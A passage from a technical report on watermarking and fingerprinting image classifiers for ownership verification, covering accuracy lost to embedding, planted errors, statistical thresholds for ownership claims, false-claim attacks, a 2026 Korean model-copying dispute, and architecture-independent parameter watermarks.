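| Spoken commands, recurrent | 98.11% | 97.50% | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.64% | 88.33% | 3.31 |
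| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.82% | 85.41% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.11% | 53.85% | 0.26 |

The paper's main figure, 0.81 points, is the average of the last column, and one row accounts for two-thirds of it. In return, surrogates gave the expected answer on 19% to 66% of the triggers, compared with less than 10% for ordinary triggers.

The two Fashion-MNIST rows differ only in the network. Without EWE, the larger ResNet is 1.2 points more accurate than the plain network. With EWE it is 2 points less accurate, so upgrading to the ResNet while keeping the watermark would lower accuracy. The ResNet's accuracy with EWE also varied by about 2 points, six times as much as the plain network's, so in an unlucky run EWE could lower its accuracy by considerably more than 3 points.

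A marked "1" shares almost no features with an ordinary "9", and the square also sets it apart from an ordinary "1". A plain network can learn early layers that blend these groups. In a ResNet, residual connections add each block's input to its output, so the differences can pass straight through to later layers. Raising $\kappa$ to force the groups to blend makes the network confuse ordinary pictures of the source and target classes. For ResNets, Jia and colleagues therefore took their triggers from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for the clothing classifier, which reduced accuracy less.

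The table understates the accuracy lost to embedding on CIFAR-100. The difference of 0.26 points is well within the spread of both models, and the comparison model is also watermarked. When Jia and colleagues increased the number of classes, both EWE and the ordinary triggers fell significantly below an unwatermarked model. They suspect that more classes mean more clusters of activations, which makes it harder to merge two of them without disturbing the rest. Zhu, Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Reliable Model Watermarking*. They marked ResNets with five schemes, and EWE was 0.8 points behind the most accurate on CIFAR-10 but 6.9 points behind on CIFAR-100.

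Later studies found that EWE loses more accuracy, relative to unmarked models, than the original paper reported. Xiao and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, and Zhu and colleagues measured 2.4 points on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Ngo and colleagues measured a loss of nearly 6 points on CIFAR-10, from 87.86% for the unmarked ResNet to about 82% with EWE, though they trained on only 70% of the training pictures. Three of the other four schemes they tested, including the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, kept accuracy close to the unmarked model's. Each of the three teams used its own settings, so an owner should treat a published embedding loss as the result of one choice of $\kappa$ and measure again at the setting that gives the persistence they need.

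### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Two models that each score 94% can give different answers on up to 12% of the test pictures, if each is wrong where the other is right. Hua and Teoh (2022), in *Deep Fidelity in DNN Watermarking*, therefore argue that accuracy is too weak a measure of a watermark's effect. They give the example of a digit classifier that scored 99.47% unmarked and 99.41% when watermarked with a trigger set. In the unmarked network, the 3s lay next to the 5s and were likely to be confused with them, but in the marked network they lay next to the 7s.

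The example is weak evidence that the watermark caused the change, because Hua and Teoh trained the marked network from scratch and attribute the change to random starting weights and picture order. A second unmarked network would probably have differed from the first too. The example does show that an owner who retrains an approved model to add a watermark gets a new model, and has to repeat any tests that depended on which mistakes the old one made.

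Their proposal, deep fidelity, applies when the owner adds a mark to a finished classifier. The marked model should keep two things: the features that the network extracts from the training pictures, meaning the activations just before the last layer, and the decision boundaries, which the weights of the last layer determine. To achieve this, they freeze the last layer and train the rest on

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\text{triggers}) + \beta \sum_i \|\tilde{z}_i - \hat{z}_i\|^2$$

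where $\hat{z}_i$ and $\tilde{z}_i$ are the features of training picture $i$ before and after marking, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A variant penalises changes in the output probabilities instead.

On CIFAR-100 the unmarked network scored 75.50%. Fine-tuning all its layers on the triggers lowered this to 74.64% and moved the features by an average squared distance of 59. With the last layer frozen and the feature penalty added, accuracy was 75.73% and the features moved by 1.5. Both versions learned all 100 triggers. Penalising changes in the weights instead lowered accuracy to 72.23%, and the features still moved by 33. Training only the last layer left the features unchanged, but the network learned just 4% of the triggers.

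Hua and Teoh measured features and last-layer weights, using only training pictures. They argue that preserving these will also preserve behaviour on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, but their experiments don't test this. The slight accuracy gains they report for some marked models are within the noise; on digits, the best gain over the unmarked two-feature network is 4 pictures in 10,000. After 50 more epochs of ordinary training, a mark they had added by fine-tuning with a frozen last layer worked on only 1.2% of the triggers, while a mark embedded by training from scratch still worked on all of them. The method that better preserves the original model is therefore less durable when customers fine-tune. With any scheme, owners can add a simple check by measuring the share of test pictures on which the marked and unmarked models give the same label.

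### Marks that persist by damaging the model

Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a watermark can survive model extraction because it has damaged part of the classifier. In a deliberately crude scheme for CIFAR-100, they labelled unaltered pictures of one class as another class and trained on them often. Surrogate models learned this mark better than any competing one. In the extreme case, the marked model assigned every picture of the source class to the wrong class, but overall accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point.

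Overall accuracy can hide the loss of an entire class. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the test images, so losing one completely lowers accuracy by at most 1 point. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the drop is at most 0.1 points, which is less than the standard error of a single accuracy measurement. A company could ship a classifier that never recognises one of its products and still meet a 0.5-point limit.

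The region that the classifier gets wrong also explains why the watermark survives in a stolen copy. The classifier mislabels pictures close to the relabelled ones, and a thief's queries include such pictures, so the surrogate learns the error too. Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published schemes. A normally trained ResNet classifies almost all of CIFAR-10's training pictures correctly, but the figure fell to 88.46% with margin-based watermarking and 95.31% with MEA-Defender, which uses blends of two classes as triggers. When the queries contained only pictures that the marked models classified correctly, the watermark's success rate on surrogates fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for margin-based watermarking and from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA-Defender. Much of MEA-Defender's persistence therefore came from the marked model's errors, while margin-based watermarking kept about two-thirds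 of its success rate without them.

They also measured how easily a small change to a picture fools each model. The change covered at most 200 pixels, under 0.5% of an Imagenette picture:

| Watermark | Accuracy | Embedding loss in points | Pictures misclassified after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.32% | – | 2.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 97.24% | 1.08 | 71.0% |
| EWE | 95.92% | 2.40 | 83.2% |
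| Margin-based | 89.80% | 8.52 | 12.3% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 10.40 | 67.1% |
| Correctly labelled triggers | 98.00% | 0.32 | 2.5% |

The accuracy a model loses when a watermark is embedded is a poor guide to how much easier the model becomes to fool. Randomised smoothing, which trains the watermark to withstand small changes to the weights, lowered accuracy by about 1 point but made the model almost 30 times as easy to fool. Margin-based watermarking lowered accuracy by 8.5 points but increased this vulnerability far less, partly because it trains the network to resist small changes to its trigger images.

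Zhu and colleagues proposed the scheme in the last row, so they had an interest in the outcome, but its principle is sound. They generate pictures that a person would label easily but ordinary classifiers get wrong, then train the marked model to label them correctly. The mark consists of these unusual correct answers instead of planted errors. The weakness is that a good independent model might also label the pictures correctly, so they subtract the model's score on a control set of similar pictures. On unmarked models, the difference was between −1% and 0.2%.

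An owner can look for damaged classes by comparing each class's accuracy with and without the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so at 76% accuracy the standard error for one class is 6 percentage points. The owner will notice a class that has collapsed but not one that has lost 5 points. Damage is most likely in the source and target classes of the trigger set, so a few thousand extra test pictures of those classes are worth collecting.

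### Planted errors in safety-relevant products

Watermarking with a trigger set usually means deliberately training the model to give wrong answers on the triggers. How much this reduces accuracy in use depends on whether real inputs can resemble the triggers. The abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues used are unlikely to appear in front of a traffic camera. A small pattern on an ordinary picture, such as a white square, is a riskier trigger because the network learns to react to the pattern on new pictures too, and a sticker on a road sign can look much like a white square. Jia and colleagues give a milder example with digits. A horizontal line near the top of a "1" makes it look like a "7", so using this as a trigger can make the model less accurate and also lead the owner to accuse an unmarked model.

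According to *StealthMark* (2026), medical scans usually contain structures that resemble triggers, so teaching a model to misread trigger scans can lower its performance on clean ones. The paper proposes a method for segmentation models, which outline an organ or a tumour. On a trigger scan, the marked model draws the same outline as an unmarked one would. The mark appears only when the verifier runs a feature-attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

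In a product where a wrong answer can injure somebody, a planted misclassification is a defect the maker introduced deliberately. The maker would have to show that the trigger cannot occur in use, and show it again whenever the product moves to a new setting. A maker who can't show this needs a watermark without planted errors.

Researchers increasingly treat preserving accuracy as a requirement in its own right. *Holmes* (2025), which covers ownership verification for fine-tuned large vision models, names harmlessness and effectiveness as two key requirements. Xiao and colleagues keep the triggers out of the ordinary classes by gathering varied pictures from outside the task and teaching the model to treat them as one additional class. The model then no longer has to separate ordinary pictures from their altered copies. They report that the model keeps its usefulness, and at least 70.15%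 of the watermark remained in surrogates even after an attempt at removal.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates the mark from normal operation in models that control robots from camera pictures and instructions. The verifier first checks that the suspect model still completes its tasks. They then replace one component, the projector, with a secret version, attach a small classifier and measure how confidently it identifies the model as marked. The secret projector never runs while the robot is in use. Because the verifier must be able to swap parts inside the suspect model, the method suits copies of openly published models better than products that don't allow this access.

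### Marks that leave the weights untouched

Chen, Zhu and colleagues avoid embedding loss altogether. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FreeMark*, put the watermark into the secret key and do not change the model. The owner chooses some training pictures, at least one per class, and averages the activations that they produce in one layer. Call this average $\bar{f}$. The owner also chooses a message $b$ and a random vector $\mu$, and then computes a secret matrix $A$ and a secret vector $d$ such that

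$$b = \Delta(A\mu), \qquad d = \alpha\bar{f} - \mu, \qquad \text{so that} \quad b = \Delta\big(A(\alpha\bar{f} - d)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ maps each number to 1 if it is zero or more and to 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. To check a suspect model, a trusted third party that stores $A$ and $d$ feeds it the same pictures, measures its average activations and applies the last formula. A copy has nearly the same activations as the original, so the formula recovers the message.

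Embedding the watermark causes no loss of accuracy by construction, so no test set is needed to prove it. In tests with 512-bit messages on five small networks, every bit was correct after fine-tuning and after light pruning. On independent models with the same architecture, 47% to 52% of the bits were wrong, about the rate expected by chance.

FreeMark leaves the weights unchanged, which makes it a fingerprint by MPAI's definition, but it has significant limitations for the owner. Reading the message requires the model's activations, so the owner cannot check an online service. The owner also cannot tell customers apart, because their copies are identical and any key that works on one works on all of them. The experiments cover only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and do not test a surrogate trained on the source model's answers. The message would probably not survive in such a surrogate,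 because it develops its own activations.

The more serious problem is proving ownership. The matrix $A$ and the message $b$ do not depend on the model, and anyone who holds the weights can compute a matching $d$, including a thief with a stolen model or a dishonest owner with a competitor's. Yao and colleagues describe the same weakness in early parameter watermarks, where someone can freeze the weights and fit a key to any message. FreeMark's evidence therefore comes entirely from the third party's records, which must show that the owner deposited the keys before the suspect model appeared.

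Other schemes change the model but try to keep its ordinary answers the same. *WaterMAS* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2024) leaves the values of the weights that carry the message unchanged and trains the model to be very sensitive to any change in them, so a thief who alters them damages its performance. Because the method makes small alterations harmful, an owner should check how it is affected by quantisation, which alters every weight slightly. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) places a digital signature checker beside the network, so inputs without a valid signature get their usual answers. The watermark then depends on the checker staying attached to every copy.

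## Setting the detection threshold and avoiding false ownership claims

The company's specification requires that 30 independent models all test negative and that the calculated probability of a chance match be below one in a million. A positive test is evidence of copying only to the extent that a copy is more likely to produce it than an independent model is. Suppose the company scans 10,000 online classifiers, 100 of which are copies of its own, with a test that catches every copy but also flags 5% of independent models. The scan flags 100 copies and 495 independent models, so about five out of six accusations are false. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the company would almost certainly make no false accusations.

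Lukas and colleagues write integrity as a condition on an unmarked model $M_0$:

$$\Delta\big(E(T,\hat{M}),\, E(T,M_0)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

$E(T,M)$ is the message that the key $T$ extracts from a model $M$, and $\Delta$ is the share of matching bits. The limit $\varepsilon$ cannot be zero, because some bits always match by chance.

### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose the owner has $N$ triggers, the classifier has $K$ classes and the owner draws each secret label at random. An independent model then gives the expected answer to each trigger with probability $q = 1/K$. The number of matches $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

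$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i}$$

With 100 triggers, an independent model matches 10 on average if there are 10 classes, and 0.1 if there are 1,000. The threshold depends on the false-positive rate that the owner can accept:

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Matches required, 10 classes | Matches required, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 3 |
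| 1 in a million | 28 | 5 |
| 1 in a billion | 33 | 7 |

The company's classifier has 1,000 classes and 100 triggers, so five matches would meet its limit of one in a million. The calculation assumes that an independent model picks the secret label no more often than any other, and that its answers to different triggers are statistically independent.

### When independent models agree more often than chance

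Both assumptions can fail, because models that learn the same task from similar pictures make similar mistakes. Suppose the 100 triggers are pictures of tiger sharks with a small square added, all labelled "hammerhead". An independent classifier might call 10% of them hammerheads, because the two sharks look alike, instead of the 0.1% expected by chance. The average number of matches would then rise from 0.1 to 10, and with a threshold of five, 98% of independent classifiers would be wrongly identified as copies.

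Lukas and colleagues implemented EWE, the entangled watermark, by choosing the two classes that the network represented most similarly. This relabelled tiger sharks as hammerheads on ImageNet and deer as frogs on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues, who invented EWE, advise choosing a target class that differs in meaning from the source class. They also offer an optional step that alters the trigger pictures until a separate, unmarked model is less confident in the target class. With those precautions, they treat chance level as a conservative upper bound on the false-positive rate for a single trigger.

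A shared target class also makes the answers depend on each other. If the square pushes one tiger shark towards "hammerhead" in an independent network, it probably does the same to others, so 100 such triggers carry less information than 100 triggers with unrelated labels.

### Calibrating on unmarked models

Instead of assuming a chance level, one can measure how unmarked models respond. Lukas and colleagues did this because the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting a threshold. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys of 100 triggers or bits each. They tested every key on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, which were mostly public networks with many different architectures. They then fitted a normal distribution to the success rates and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time (p = 0.05).

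The last column below gives the threshold that the same normal approximation produces if every match is due to chance. This column is not from the study.

| Scheme | Expected answer | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | From chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Random class for each abstract picture | 15.04% | 0.66% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
| Unrelated | One class for pictures from another domain | 14.85% | 0.74% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
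| DAWN | Randomly changed class | 16.41% | 0.61% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
| Content | One class for pictures with a white square | 7.17% | 0.18% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
| Noise | One class for pictures with added noise | 48.67% | 2.29% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
| EWE | One class for pictures with a small square | 5.18% | 16.38% | 14.93% / 0.62% |
| Frontier Stitching | True class of slightly altered pictures | 53.30% | 71.64% | – |
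| Blackmarks | Bits, read from groups of classes | 62.25% | 80.73% | 58.22% |
| DeepSigns | Bits, read from activations | 52.54% | 58.48% | 58.22% |
| Uchida | Bits, read from weights | 57.98% | 58.17% | 58.22% |
| DeepMarks | Correlation with a signature | 39.64% | 31.83% | – |

Chance predicts the threshold well for Adi, Unrelated, DAWN and Uchida, where the expected answer has little to do with what the model has learned, but poorly where the two are related. The Noise threshold on CIFAR-10 is more than three times chance, probably because the noisy pictures were cats labelled "dog", and classifiers easily confuse cats with dogs. The EWE threshold is below chance on CIFAR-10, since hardly any network mistakes a deer for a frog, but 26 times chance on ImageNet.

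Frontier Stitching fails for a different reason. Its triggers are images altered to mislead a classifier, and the marked model learns to label them correctly. Half of them never misled the source model, so an unmarked model can score about 50%. An independent developer who trains a network to resist such images will raise its score further without having seen the source model. A threshold calibrated on networks without this training may therefore become too low as the training spreads.

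A scheme's threshold does not carry over from one dataset to another. An owner who applied the EWE threshold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would accuse many independent models. An owner who applied Adi's 15% threshold to ImageNet would judge a surrogate that matched 10 of 100 triggers to be independent, although the probability of that result by chance alone is about $10^{-17}$. For Content, Noise, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks, the threshold also changed with the scheme's settings on the same dataset, and the table gives the highest value found.

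These thresholds are suitable for comparing how well watermarks survive, which was the study's purpose, but they are too low for an accusation. They allow one independent model in 20 to test positive, and sometimes more. Adi's ImageNet threshold is 0.66%, so a single match in 100 triggers exceeds it. By the binomial formula, an independent model has a 9.5% chance of at least one match. This is above 5% because the normal curve fits badly when the expected number of matches is far below one.

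The match rate measured on the company's 30 independent models can replace $1/K$ in the binomial formula as a more realistic value. If the highest rate among them is 5% of the triggers, the threshold for a one-in-a-million chance of a false ownership claim rises from 5 matches to 19.

*Membership is Ownership* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test ownership of diffusion models, a type of image generator. The owner submits a set of training pictures, and the test compares the suspect model's error score on each one with a cut-off. The cut-off is calibrated so that a model not trained on the picture scores below it one time in 1,000. The result is positive only if the binomial probability of at least that many low scores is at most one in a million, which for 100 pictures again requires five low scores. The suspect's errors must also be lower than those of reference models. The one-in-a-million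 bound holds only if the calibration also fits the suspect model and the pictures' scores are independent.

### How many triggers a test needs

The threshold also determines how large the trigger set must be, because surrogates often lose part of the mark. Jia and colleagues calculated how many queries an owner needs to claim ownership of a model with 95% confidence, taking chance level as the false-positive rate. If the success rate on the surrogate is above 23%, 30 queries, the minimum for their statistical test, are enough. At 18.74%, the lowest rate they saw for EWE on a surrogate, the owner needs just under 100. The number of queries needed rises steeply as the success rate approaches chance.

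Ninety-five per cent confidence is a low standard for an accusation. If the owner wants a false-positive rate of one in a million and a 95% chance of detecting the surrogate, they need roughly 600 queries on a ten-class task with a watermark success rate of 18.74%. With 1,000 classes and the same success rate, 50 queries would be enough if the chance level really is 0.1%. Four matches would meet the threshold, and the surrogate would produce about nine on average.

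A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so repeating a query adds no evidence. Six hundred queries therefore require 600 different triggers, enough to risk the loss of accuracy that comes with large trigger sets. The owner should estimate how much of the watermark will survive in surrogate models before choosing the size of the set.

### The dishonest accuser

The discussion so far has assumed an honest owner who could make a false claim only by accident. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers an accuser who wants to take credit for somebody else's model. The accuser presents a source model and a trigger set to a judge, who runs the triggers on the suspect model. The judge accepts the claim if the triggers work on both models and the accuser registered the evidence before the suspect registered theirs.

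"False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution" shows that an accuser can prepare a trigger set in advance that independent models will match. The accuser doesn't need access to the suspect model, which may not even exist yet. The experiments covered four watermarks and two passive fingerprints, with 100 triggers each, on CIFAR-10, ten ImageNet classes and photographs of faces. The false claims also succeeded against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that the researchers could only query. Rekognition gave the expected answer to 68.4% of the triggers, well above most of the thresholds considered in the paper.

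The accuser does not need a good model either. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75.0% accuracy could falsely claim an independent model with 86.3%. The accuser mainly needs data that resembles the suspect's training data, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer. The evidence is strongest for small classification tasks, since even the ImageNet experiment had only ten classes.

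Whether a false claim succeeds depends partly on how the judge sets the threshold. Liu and colleagues compare three ways:

- Independent: the judge trains several independent models and takes the highest success rate among them.
- Extracted: the judge derives several surrogates from a source model and takes the lowest success rate among them.
- Mixed: the judge averages the success rates of independent and extracted models.

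The judge must fix the threshold before any claim arrives, so they have to train their own source model and create their own trigger set. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in the setting hardest for the accuser, where the two models had different architectures and shared no training images. The last row shows dataset inference, which checks whether the suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Its figures are effect sizes instead of success rates.

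| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim against an independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Watermark with triggers from a secret encoder | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Passive fingerprint | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Dataset inference | 90.0% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 100% |

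Every false claim passed both the independent and mixed thresholds. At the extracted threshold, false claims failed against the encoder scheme on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against DAWN in this hardest setting.

The independent threshold can produce false claims even when everybody is honest. If the judge trains $n$ similar models and uses their highest score as the threshold, the next independent model exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 9% for ten models and 3% for 30. The extracted threshold protects accused developers the most but misses real copies. Liu and colleagues made their surrogates by fine-tuning the source model, which keeps most of the mark. The EWE surrogates that Jia and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 kept only 18.74%, and would be judged independent at both the mixed and extracted thresholds.

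Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice, but averaging two groups does not hold either error rate at a chosen level. An owner with a stated false-positive limit should set the threshold using independent models and the binomial formula, then check that the expected surrogates score above it.

In the last row, the independent threshold is higher than the extracted one. Independent models scored up to 90% because they had learned from similar pictures, while a surrogate scored as low as 72.8%, so no threshold can separate the two groups. EWE had the same problem on the face photographs, where the independent threshold was 3.7% and the extracted one was 2.0%.

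### What a timestamp proves

Liu and colleagues include a timestamped commitment in every claim they test. The commitment works like the publicly dated hashes that Szyller and colleagues propose. The commitment covers the accuser's identity, the model, the triggers and the labels, so the accuser cannot change any of them later without the judge noticing.

Registering a watermark before releasing the model stops false claims by anyone who needs to see the model first. Someone who adds a second mark to a stolen copy, finds triggers that happen to fit it, or fits a key to the published weights can only register after release, so the owner's earlier registration takes precedence.

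A timestamp does not show that the evidence is genuine. The false claims against independent models passed every check because the accuser had registered the triggers early. Timestamps also protect only developers who register their models, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp. An accuser can register evidence today against a model without one, and can make the false claim easier by querying the model and tailoring the evidence to it. Developers who never intend to accuse anyone therefore still have a reason to register each model before release.

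### Remedies

Liu and colleagues discuss several defences and find a weakness in each:

- The judge can ask for a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the scheme. For watermarks, the proof cannot cover how the accuser picked the trigger pictures, and for fingerprints it would have to cover the whole training run, which is far too expensive.
- The judge can train independent models and reject any trigger set that matches them too. An accuser who studies the judge's models through repeated disputes may get around this, so the judge has to limit or charge for claims. The check also fails against unregistered models, because the accuser can fit the evidence to one suspect.
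- The judge can create the trigger set. For a watermark this involves the judge in every model before release, even if no dispute ever follows. It does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from clients' queries.
- In DAWN, clients can sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them later. An accuser could still work with a dishonest client.
- Developers can train their own models to resist misleading pictures. On CIFAR-10 this cut the false claim's success rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The 32.5% is still above the mixed threshold for Adi's scheme.

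The second remedy is the most useful for an ordinary owner, who can do part of it in advance by registering the triggers together with their results on 30 independent models. A judge can then repeat the test on new models and check whether the results are similar.

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that passive fingerprints, which compare the outputs of two models, have the same problem. If the accuser picks inputs that every competent model answers confidently and correctly, all models look alike. For a method called ModelDiff, tested on a dataset of dog breeds, the average distance between the source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for genuine copies.

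Their remedy is to fix the answer in advance. The owner adjusts the test inputs until the source model's outputs match a chosen string of +1s and −1s, and the verifier compares the suspect model's outputs with that string instead of with the source model's outputs. They report that all false claims failed, no independent model tested positive and they recognised every reused model. For watermarks too, an answer that a competent model would give anyway is poor evidence of ownership.

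*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) instead relies on the platform that hosts the models. An accuser might falsely claim that a model is the parent of someone else's, perhaps by using a stolen grandparent from the same family. The platform keeps the records of parent models, including their starting weights, so the accuser cannot alter or invent them. This helps when both models are on a platform that keeps such records, but is of little use against a private service.

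### Keys that are almost right

A watermarked model may respond to other people's keys as well as the owner's. This problem is separate from integrity, which concerns whether other models respond to the owner's key. A network trained to react to a small pattern will usually react to similar patterns too, so a stranger may find a working key without knowing the secret one. The stranger could then present that key as proof of ownership, and the owner would need the earlier timestamp to win the dispute.

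*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "specificity" to mean how precisely a watermarked model responds to its key. It measures this by adding increasing random noise to the key until the model rates the secret label and the next most likely class as equally likely. The score is the standard deviation of the noise at that point, averaged over the keys, so a lower score means a more specific mark. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, EWE, which ties its triggers to ordinary features, scored 0.386, making it the least specific of the ten schemes compared. Noise scored 0.368, Content 0.351 and Adi's abstract pictures 0.066.

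SEW trains the model on two extra groups of images, one with the exact key and the secret label, and one with slightly noisy keys and the true labels. The score fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and accuracy from 93.03% to 92.79%.

A very specific watermark is easier to miss. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs, the watermark's success rate fell from 100% to 15%. With ten classes, an independent model matches at least 15 of 100 triggers by chance 7% of the time, so this result would not prove ownership. The noise also cut the model's accuracy from 92.97% to 62.56%, which would make it too inaccurate to be useful as a service. An owner should still check that the watermark can be detected after milder changes, such as resizing or compressing images.

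### The Solar Open dispute

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 illustrates the risk of accusing a developer of copying without comparing the suspect model with independent ones. On 1 January, the head of Sionic AI claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage's language model Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. This test was a passive fingerprint, since nobody had planted a mark. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch.

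Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day. Digital Today reported that about 70 officials from industry and government attended, and that Upstage disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The accuser apologised on 3 January, saying he had thought it right to go public quickly, before further checks.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the error. The original analysis used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of weights $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction. The new one subtracts each list's average first, which gives the Pearson correlation:

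$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad r(a,b) = \cos(a-\bar{a},\; b-\bar{b})$$

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two LayerNorm weight vectors point in roughly the same direction. In their most similar layer, Solar and GLM had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but Microsoft's independently developed Phi model also reached about 0.99 with each of them. After subtracting each vector's mean, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01 across all layers, and Phi's correlation with either was just as close to zero. INTELLECT-3, which its developers derived from GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with it.

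A comparison with Phi would have revealed the problem before the accusation. The low correlation does not prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI notes that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of such a model and cannot settle the question alone. The training records were stronger evidence, so a developer who might face an accusation should keep them.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Qwen-2.5 14B because the spread of attention weights varies across layers in a similar way in both models, with an average correlation of 0.927. The paper reports that this far exceeds the usual similarity between models. It presents only the accuser's case, whose strength depends on how often unrelated models of similar design have correlations this high.

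MDIR, a newer fingerprinting method from Xu and colleagues, reconstructs which weights in two language models correspond and reports a p-value, the probability of a match this close arising by chance. A p-value is easier to judge than a raw similarity score, but its reliability depends on the method's assumptions about how independent models resemble each other.

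## Making one scheme work across architectures

The company has to choose a scheme before it knows every network it will ship. This year's classifier may be a ResNet and next year's a vision transformer, and a thief who copies either may train a network of a third kind. A paper that describes its scheme as general or model-agnostic can mean any of three things:

- The owner can embed the mark in networks of many architectures.
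- The owner can still read the mark after somebody rewrites the network into another form that computes the same function.
- The mark passes to a surrogate whose architecture differs from the source model's.

A scheme can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, a parameter watermark may fit into any network but not transfer to a surrogate trained on the source model's outputs, because the surrogate has its own weights.

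### What Uchida's scheme assumes about a layer

The scheme of Uchida and colleagues averages the filters of one layer, multiplies the result by a secret matrix and reads the signs as bits. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) restates it in notation that makes its assumptions clear. A convolutional layer has $n$ filters, each covering $s \times s$ pixels and $d$ input channels, so its weights form an $s \times s \times d \times n$ block. Averaging over the filters and flattening the result gives a list $w$ of $M = s^2 d$ numbers, which is 576 for 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels. The secret matrix $X$ has one row per message bit and one column per number in $w$.

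For a message $b$ of $T$ bits, the penalty that the owner adds during training is

$$E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big), \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is the usual loss of a very simple classifier, except that training adjusts the input $w$ and keeps the matrix $X$ fixed.

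The matrix multiplication and the reading of signs work on any list of numbers, but the averaging is defined over filters and suits some layers better than others. In a fully connected layer, the owner can average over neurons instead. A feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, so averaging leaves 768 numbers, enough for a 256-bit message. MobileNet, a network for phones, is harder to watermark because many of its filters are depthwise, meaning that each covers a single channel. In those layers $d$ is 1 and averaging 3 × 3 filters leaves only nine numbers, so the owner has to use another layer. The matrix $X$ must also match the length of the list, so a new architecture usually needs a new key.

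Other white-box schemes depend more heavily on the architecture. Passport schemes, for example, replace the network's normalisation layers, so they need an architecture that has them.

### NeuralMark: selecting weights with the mark itself

Yao and colleagues remove the averaging over filters in their scheme NeuralMark. The owner draws a random key matrix $K$ and computes the mark from it with a hash function:

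$$b = H(K)$$

The hash function, SHAKE-256, produces an output of any chosen length, here 256 bits. The owner picks a layer and flattens its weights into one list. They repeat the 256 bits along the list and keep the weights that line up with a 1, which is about half of them. They filter the remaining weights the same way, for four rounds in total by default, which leaves about a sixteenth of the layer. They then average neighbouring weights in groups to get a short list of fixed length. From there the scheme works like Uchida's, with $K$ as the secret matrix.

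Because the list is flat and the final length is fixed, the shape of the layer hardly matters. A late layer of VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights, and the ViT-B/16 layer above has 768 × 3,072, so both have 2,359,296 weights. Four rounds leave about 147,000 weights in either case, so the same key matrix fits both.

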